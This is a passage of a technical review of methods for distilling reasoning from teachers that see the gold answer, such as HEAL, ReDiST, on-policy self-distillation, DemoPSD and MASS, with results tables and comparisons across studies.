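$$R = \frac{\text{perplexity of } s}{-\log P(a^* \mid q, \text{text up to and including } s) + 0.01}$$

Perplexity measures how surprising the paragraph is to a model that sees only the question and the text before it. The denominator is small when the gold answer *a*\* is almost certain. A paragraph with a perplexity of 2 that leaves the answer's log-probability at −4 scores about 0.5. One with a perplexity of 8 that raises the log-probability to −0.1 scores about 73. A sentence like "since the reference answer is 36, the final answer is 36" scores highly because it is surprising and makes the answer almost certain. The filter ignores the last two paragraphs, where a chain normally states its conclusion, and ranks chains by their highest remaining score.

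Contrastive decoding favours words that depend on the answer, whereas this filter removes chains in which the answer appears too abruptly. But a good insight can also be surprising and settle the question. When GPT-5.4 judged 30 of the rejected chains, it found 13 acceptable. It found faults in 8 of 30 repaired chains before filtering, in 3 of 30 after filtering, and in 1 of 30 answer-blind chains. These samples are small, and a language model can miss errors in mathematics, but the results suggest that the filter removes many bad chains along with some good ones.

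The table gives the student's accuracy in per cent, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks and GPQA-Diamond.

| Student | Before training | Answer-blind, 30 attempts per problem | Answer-blind, as many attempts as HEAL | HEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 40.6 | 49.3 | 51.1 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 25.1 | 35.2 | 36.5 | 42.6 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 60.9 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 66.5 |

The fourth column is a fair test of whether seeing the answer saves the teacher effort, because there the answer-blind teacher gets up to 260 attempts at the hardest problems, the same number as HEAL. HEAL still leads by 2.8 to 7.8 points.

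Some of that lead comes from training in stages, which the answer-blind students in the table didn't have. Without the stages, the 14-billion-parameter student's average falls from 58.9% to 54.7%, which is still above 51.1%. Removing the filter instead lowers the 58.9% to 54.2%, and removing the repaired chains lowers it to 54.4%. Cutting each attempt at a random point rather than at the jump in entropy lowers it only to 56.1%, so where the attempt is cut matters less than continuing from the teacher's own attempt. The reported margins of error come from testing each trained student repeatedly, not from repeating the training, so differences of a point or two could be chance.

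A teacher that saw the answer wrote nearly two-fifths of HEAL's chains. The share was not much higher in Lee and colleagues' rescue test on Qwen3-8B, where rescue did harm. Differences between the students may explain the different outcomes. Qwen3-8B already scored 95% on MATH-500 and had little to gain from new problems, while HEAL's students were weaker and learned from a larger model. HEAL also filters its chains for shortcuts. The comparison doesn't show whether students learn as much from a repaired chain as from an answer-blind chain for the same problem, because HEAL uses repairs only where answer-blind chains are scarce or missing.

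### Rewriting the student's draft

ReDiST, the method in *Beyond the Answer* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), starts from the student's attempt instead of the teacher's. It is for questions that require combining facts from several supplied documents. The main student is Qwen3-8B, and the teacher is Qwen3-14B.

The student writes four drafts for each question, and a program selects one, preferring drafts with the correct answer. If the selected draft is correct, the teacher improves it without being given the gold answer separately. If the draft is wrong, the teacher also receives the gold answer, with a warning that the answer is "a checking hint, not evidence". The teacher must support each step from the documents and not mention the hint. In either case, the teacher writes four versions.

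An untrained copy of the student then reads each version and answers the question. The program discards versions that lead the copy to a wrong answer and, from the rest, keeps the one that makes the gold answer most probable. If every repair of a wrong draft fails this test, the student trains on the answer alone. Like simulatability, the test could favour reasoning that gives the answer away, though another filter removes versions that state it outright.

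Of 4,000 training questions, 1,625 had no correct draft, and the teacher successfully repaired a draft for 1,004 of them. Its repairs changed about 30% of the text, compared with about 1% for its revisions of correct drafts. Each repair appears four times in the training data, so about 60% of the examples contain reasoning the teacher wrote while it could see the answer.

The table gives the percentage of questions that Qwen3-8B answered exactly right. The training questions came from MuSiQue, and the other two datasets test whether the skill carries over.

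| Training data | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 51.6 | 50.3 |
| Answers only | 56.2 | 47.9 | 49.7 |
| Student's own correct drafts | 42.6 | 52.1 | 51.2 |
| The same, with STaR-style rescue | 51.0 | 61.3 | 58.3 |
| Answer-blind teacher chains, best of three selection methods | 56.8 | 63.0 | 60.7 |
| ReDiST | 58.4 | 68.6 | 63.3 |

Rescue helped here, unlike in Lee and colleagues' test. It increased the number of usable questions from 1,466 to 3,671, and the student had much more room to improve than on MATH-500. The documents also limit what a teacher can invent, because a valid explanation has to use facts that the student will also see.

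ReDiST does better than answer-blind teacher chains on all three datasets, but only its lead on 2Wiki is clearly larger than the uncertainty from testing on 1,000 questions. ReDiST also has the advantage of training on more questions, 3,691 compared with 2,477 for the answer-blind methods. With the smaller Qwen3-4B as the student, one answer-blind method scored slightly higher than ReDiST on 2Wiki, 63.5% to 63.0%.

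Starting from the student's draft was important. When Li and colleagues gave the teacher the same access to the answer but no draft, the student's score on 2Wiki fell from 68.6% to 48.3%, lower than before training. Their test of the repairs is less informative. Replacing the repairs with the original failed drafts lowered the score to 62.6%, but those drafts often support a wrong answer and the training data pair them with the right one, so repaired reasoning should do better whether or not the teacher saw the answer. They did not test repairs by a teacher that had not seen the answer, which would have measured what seeing it adds.

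The choice of teacher also made a large difference. Gemma4-26B-A4B and Qwen3-14B repaired similar shares of the failed drafts (62.2% and 61.8%), but their students scored 62.4% and 68.6% on 2Wiki, respectively. Every repair that passed the test had led the untrained student to the gold answer, so passing is a poor predictor of how much a student will learn from a repair.

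## Teachers that see the answer and score the student's own reasoning

The teacher in ReDiST rewrites the student's draft, but in 2026 many researchers had the teacher only score it. In on-policy self-distillation, the student attempts a problem, and a copy of the same model that also sees the gold answer or a worked solution assigns probabilities to the tokens at each position in the attempt. The student then trains to match those probabilities. The method is "on-policy" because the student trains on text it wrote itself. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, put the number of papers in this field at more than two hundred by August.

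The teacher scores the student's reasoning instead of writing its own, so it doesn't produce a chain that states the answer early. But the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, which still depend on the answer.

### One training step

Zhao, Xie and colleagues introduced the method in *Self-Distilled Reasoner* in January 2026. Fine-tuning on worked solutions gives the student feedback on every token, but the student didn't write the text. Reinforcement learning uses the student's own attempts, but gives each attempt a single reward for reaching the right answer. Zhao and colleagues wanted feedback on every token of the student's own text, without needing a larger teacher.

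1. The student reads a question *q* and writes an attempt *y* of up to 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the student from before training, reads the question, a worked solution *s* and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. The student's attempt follows, where the teacher's own solution would normally go.
3. At each position in the attempt, both models give a probability for every possible next token.
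4. A program measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and averages this over the attempt.
5. Training adjusts the student to reduce the average. The teacher doesn't change.

The loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{n} \sum_{v} P_T(v \mid q, s, y_1, \ldots, y_{n-1}) \log \frac{P_T(v \mid q, s, y_1, \ldots, y_{n-1})}{P_S(v \mid q, y_1, \ldots, y_{n-1})}$$

where *P*<sub>T</sub> is the teacher's probability, *P*<sub>S</sub> is the student's, and *v* runs over the whole vocabulary. The inner sum is zero when the two models agree.

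Suppose the student is asked which two primes multiply to 8,633 and has written "Let's try dividing by". To keep the example small, suppose only three tokens can come next.

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.25 |
| 13 | 0.29 | 0.10 | −0.11 |
| 89 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 2.46 |

The token "89" accounts for most of the loss, so training makes the student more likely to try 89 first. Although the teacher wrote nothing, the student may learn to name a factor immediately without searching, just as it might from a chain written by a teacher that saw the answer.

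Zhao and colleagues cap each token's contribution because they found that the two models' predictions can differ more on stylistic words than on mathematical ones. A contribution above the cap is constant, so it no longer pulls the student towards that token. Qiu and Agarwal (2026) used a cap of 0.05 when they reimplemented the method in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*. In this example, that cap would remove the pull towards 89.

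### An older theory of privileged information

Robert and Qader trace the idea to Vapnik and Vashist, who set out a theory of learning with privileged information in 2009. In that theory, the learner isn't supposed to copy the privileged information, which helps identify difficult examples but isn't used in the final decision.

In a later robotics experiment, a driving program that knew the exact position of everything in the scene taught a second program that had only a camera. This worked because the second program could recover those positions from the image. In other experiments, the teacher acted on facts that the student could not observe, and the student learned poor behaviour. Robert and Qader conclude that privileged information helps only if the student can reconstruct it when working alone. In the 8,633 example, the student can reconstruct a plan such as "test the primes in order"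 from the question, but it can reconstruct the factor 89 only by doing the search.

### Gains and losses on the same model

In Zhao and colleagues' best-known result, self-distillation raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 36.7% to 43.9% after 50 training steps, but accuracy slipped to 41.1% by step 100. The model's average accuracy over three competitions rose from 37.1% to 42.5% at step 100. Reinforcement learning reached 37.7% at its best. It used eight attempts per problem, each up to 16,000 tokens long, while self-distillation used one short attempt. Ordinary fine-tuning on the worked solutions lowered the average to 35.8%.

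Larger students gained less. At step 100, Qwen3-8B had risen from 61.8% to 63.4% and Qwen3-4B only from 61.2% to 61.4%. Zhao and colleagues also report each model's best score during training, which is higher, but choosing a checkpoint by its test score inflates any method's results.

Kaur, Ri and colleagues reported the opposite result in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (July 2026). They trained five models that write long chains of reasoning before responding, and accuracy fell in all five, by 0.8 to 6.4 points. The largest drop, for Qwen3-1.7B, was 17% of that model's original score.

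One difference between the experiments was the student's thinking mode, a switch in Qwen3 models that turns the long chain of thought on or off. Zhao and colleagues turned it off while the student wrote its training attempts, and left it on for the teacher and the final test. The table gives average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025.

| Experiment | Thinking in the student's training attempts | Before | After |
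|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | Off | 37.1 | 42.5 |
| Kaur and colleagues, Qwen3-1.7B | On | 37.2 | 30.8 |
| Kaur and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | On | 59.1 | 53.2 |
| Kaur and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | Off | 59.1 | 59.0 |

When thinking was turned off in training, Qwen3-4B no longer got worse, but it didn't improve either. The two groups also measured the distance between teacher and student differently. Zhao and colleagues had tried the type of measure Kaur and colleagues used, and it gave a smaller improvement on AIME 2025.

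Kaur and colleagues' best evidence that giving the teacher the solution causes the harm comes from a test with a larger teacher. Qwen3-8B raised Qwen3-1.7B's score from 37.2% to 39.2% when it was given only the problem. When the teacher was also given the worked solution, the student's score fell to 35.0%.

Training hurt the students only when they were allowed long responses. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per response, the trained models did as well as before or better. At 32,000 tokens and above, they lost that advantage, and their responses were much shorter than the original model's. When Kaur and colleagues showed the Qwen3 teachers the solutions, the teachers also wrote short responses but still solved the problems. The students learned to write short responses too, but they had to solve problems without seeing the solution.

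### Answers, solutions and hints

If the student can't use the extra information the teacher gets, giving the teacher less of it might work better. *DOPD* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five options with Qwen3-8B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B as the student. The table gives the student's scores on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, and LiveBench, a general benchmark.

| What the teacher saw besides the problem | C-Eval | LiveBench |
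|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 59.5 | 36.7 |
| Nothing | 63.0 | 39.4 |
| Step-by-step hints with the working carried out | 63.1 | 38.9 |
| Summarized hints | 65.8 | 43.6 |
| Step-by-step hints without the working | 71.3 | 49.8 |

Before training, the student scored 60.4 and 35.4, so training with a stronger teacher that saw the final answer slightly lowered its C-Eval score.

The 71.3 needs careful interpretation because it is also the main score of Yu and colleagues' full method, which shows the hints to a copy of the student as well. If the teacher and the copy still disagree about a token, the difference is more likely to reflect ability than access to the hints, so the method gives that token more weight when the teacher is more confident than the copy. When Yu and colleagues gave hints to the teacher alone and weighted every token equally, the student improved early and then got worse.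 Having a stronger model, GPT-5.4, write the hints could also have helped, but that can't be the whole explanation if hints that included the working did no better than no hints.

Other comparisons favour partial information too. In *PreSO* (2026), training with a hint that omitted the answer raised accuracy from about 14% to above 16%, while training with full solutions cut it to between 2% and 3%. In *SAPD* (2026), the student averaged 47.87% when the teacher saw only the part of the solution for the current step, and 45.00% when it saw the whole solution. The student averaged 45.65% when the teacher saw the wrong part, so it matters which part the teacher sees as well as how much.

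Researchers disagree about whether showing the teacher only the answer is worse than showing it a full solution. Robert and Qader rank the answer as the riskiest thing to show, partly because of Yu and colleagues' result. Kaur and colleagues found the reverse in their models, where accuracy stayed close to the original with the answer alone and fell most with the full solution. The conflict may come from differences between the teachers. A larger teacher's scores can help the student without the answer, and showing it the answer can make those scores less useful. When the teacher is a copy of the student, its scores offer little beyond what is in its prompt, and the answer alone adds very little text to that prompt. Nobody has yet compared all the options with the same models and the same kind of teacher.

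### Why "wait" and "maybe" become rarer

Baumann and colleagues describe the training signal in terms of a single number for each token *t* that the student wrote:

$$A(t) = \log P_T(t \mid q, s, \text{text so far}) - \log P_S(t \mid q, \text{text so far})$$

Training makes the token more likely if *A* is positive and less likely if *A* is negative. At the start, the teacher and student are the same model, so *A* measures only the effect of seeing the solution. Contrastive decoding raises the same kind of ratio to find words that depend on the answer.

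*Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* (2026) identifies a bias in these teachers' scores. Tokens that the solution already implies get a positive score. Tokens such as "wait" and "maybe" get a negative one because reasoning written with the solution in view seldom backtracks, even though a student working without the solution needs to.

Kaur and colleagues show this in reasoning chains that Qwen3-1.7B generated. In one that reached the right answer, the word "but" scored −12.70 when the teacher, Qwen3-8B, was shown answer information, meaning that the teacher gave it a probability about 330,000 times lower than the student did. In a chain that ended in a wrong answer, the words "But" and "wait" scored −1.96 and −4.97, so training would have made the student less likely to reconsider. When the same teacher was shown only the problem, its scores generally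 supported such words.

Before training, the student, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote "wait" 3.85 times per 1,000 tokens. Training with a teacher that saw only the problem left the rate almost unchanged at 3.79, while training with a teacher that saw the solution reduced it to 2.54.

It is less clear whether this causes the loss of accuracy, and Kaur and colleagues don't claim that it does. Across their five self-distilled models, words that mark backtracking fell by only about 2%, from 6.45 to 6.29 per 1,000 tokens. That seems too small to explain much, unless the missing words came at the moments that mattered most.

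A more direct test is to remove expressions of uncertainty deliberately. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes fine-tuning models on 800 of their own reasoning chains, generated without such expressions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B fell from 50.0% to 30.0% on AIME 2024, and Qwen3-8B-Base fell from 16.7% to 3.3%. These drops are measured against the models before training, so fine-tuning itself could account for part of them. The test also has only 30 questions, so a 20-point drop is six questions.

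*Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* moves the student away from the informed teacher rather than toward it, and stops doing so once the teacher's predictions become too certain. On five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters, this matched a strong reinforcement learning baseline in a tenth to a half of the training steps and improved final accuracy by up to 11.5 points. These results suggest that the teacher's preferences are not mostly good guidance for the student.

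*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) warns that a model trained this way may give wrong answers with unwarranted confidence. Readers who rely on words like "maybe" to spot doubtful answers would lose that warning.

### Do the gains come from the solution?

In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (October 2026), Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues repeated the main experiments and found that many of the gains didn't carry over to new problems. They tested Zhao and colleagues' method and a related one, SDPO, whose teacher sees a successful attempt by the student and any error messages from running the student's code.

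SDPO's developers trained and tested it on the same programming problems, hiding half of each problem's test cases during training. Adhinarta and colleagues instead kept half the problems out of training. The table gives the change in score, in percentage points, after 200 training steps.

| Model | SDPO, training problems with hidden tests | SDPO, new problems | Reinforcement learning, new problems |
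|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO had mostly taught the models to solve the problems they trained on. The pattern was similar in science. Training Qwen3-8B with SDPO on chemistry questions raised its chemistry score from 41.3% to 77.7%, more than reinforcement learning did, but lowered its average in four other areas by 16.6 points. Reinforcement learning on the same questions raised that average by 1.6 points. However, Robert and Qader note that SDPO's developers found SDPO did less damage to earlier abilities than reinforcement learning.

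In mathematics, Adhinarta and colleagues found that showing the teacher the worked solution barely changed its probabilities. They attribute most of Zhao and colleagues' gains to a mismatch in thinking modes, in which a teacher with thinking on passed some of that behaviour to a student that wrote with thinking off.

Qiu and Agarwal tested this explanation with a control teacher that had the same settings but saw only the problem. Earlier work had often lacked this control. The largest lasting gains came from a teacher with thinking on and a student that trained and took the test with thinking off. In that setup, the control teacher's students scored higher than those of the teacher that saw the answer at every size, by 1.4 points at 1.7 billion parameters, 15.2 at 4 billion and 8.6 at 8 billion, though the smallest difference could be chance. When students took the test with thinking on,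 as Zhao and colleagues' did, the differences between the two teachers were small and mixed.

The teacher does use the solution. Qiu and Agarwal collected competition problems that Qwen3-8B had failed in all twelve attempts. On new attempts, it solved none without the solution and 58.6% with it. When it took over a student's attempt just after a mistake, it reached a valid solution 88.5% of the time if it was shown the solution and 63.0% of the time if it was not.

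A teacher that sees the solution is much worse at finding the mistake in a student's attempt than at reaching the right answer from it. Qiu and Agarwal showed teachers of three sizes the start of an attempt that contained an error, along with the solution, and the teachers flagged the error only 13% to 26% of the time. A teacher can get from a faulty attempt to the right answer by following the solution in its prompt, without identifying the faulty step. Scoring a student's attempt depends on telling good steps from bad ones, so that is the skill to check, rather than whether the teacher can solve the problem.

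These measurements also help explain why Zhao and colleagues found gains while Kaur and colleagues found losses. When the teacher had thinking on, showing it the solution changed its distance from the student nearly twice as much on attempts written with thinking on as on attempts written with thinking off. The solution therefore had the most influence in the setting where Kaur and colleagues found losses.

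Showing the teacher the solution may still help in some settings. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) reports that changing which student attempts were used for training, while keeping the reference material the same, could turn a benefit into a loss or a loss into a benefit.

### Weakening the teacher's preferences

Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DemoPSD*, reduce the teacher's influence wherever it disagrees strongly with the student. Instead of the teacher's probabilities, the student trains towards a blend:

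$$P_{\text{target}}(v) \propto P_T(v)^{1-\alpha} \, P_S(v)^{\alpha}$$

The weight α is 0 when the two models agree and rises towards a fixed maximum as they diverge. In the example with 8,633, an α of 0.5 would give "89" a target of 11% instead of 60%. On science questions, the blend improved accuracy by up to 4.2%, and the student's predictions stayed more varied during training than with SDPO. But the models can also disagree strongly because the student is making a mistake and the teacher is right, and the blend weakens those corrections too.

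In *MASS* (Liu, Delafrooz Noroozi and Madhow, 2026), a program splits the worked solution into short spans and makes several copies, each with different spans hidden at random. The teacher scores the student's attempt once with each copy, and the student trains towards the average. If half of the copies hid every mention of 89, the average probability for that token would be about 30%. The program also gives less weight to positions where the teacher's scores vary too much across copies for the average to be reliable, and adjusts over time which spans it hides.

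The table gives average accuracy on the same three competitions as before.

| Model | Before training | Full solution | Masked solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.0 | 41.2 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.0 | 69.0 | 73.2 |
| OLMo-7B | 61.3 | 63.1 | 68.1 |

Students whose teacher saw a partly masked solution also kept most of their hesitation words, while those whose teacher saw the full solution steadily lost them. The main comparison doesn't include a teacher that saw only the problem, so it can't show whether masking has a 5-point advantage over the full solution on Qwen3-1.7B because a masked solution improves the teaching or only because it harms the teaching less.
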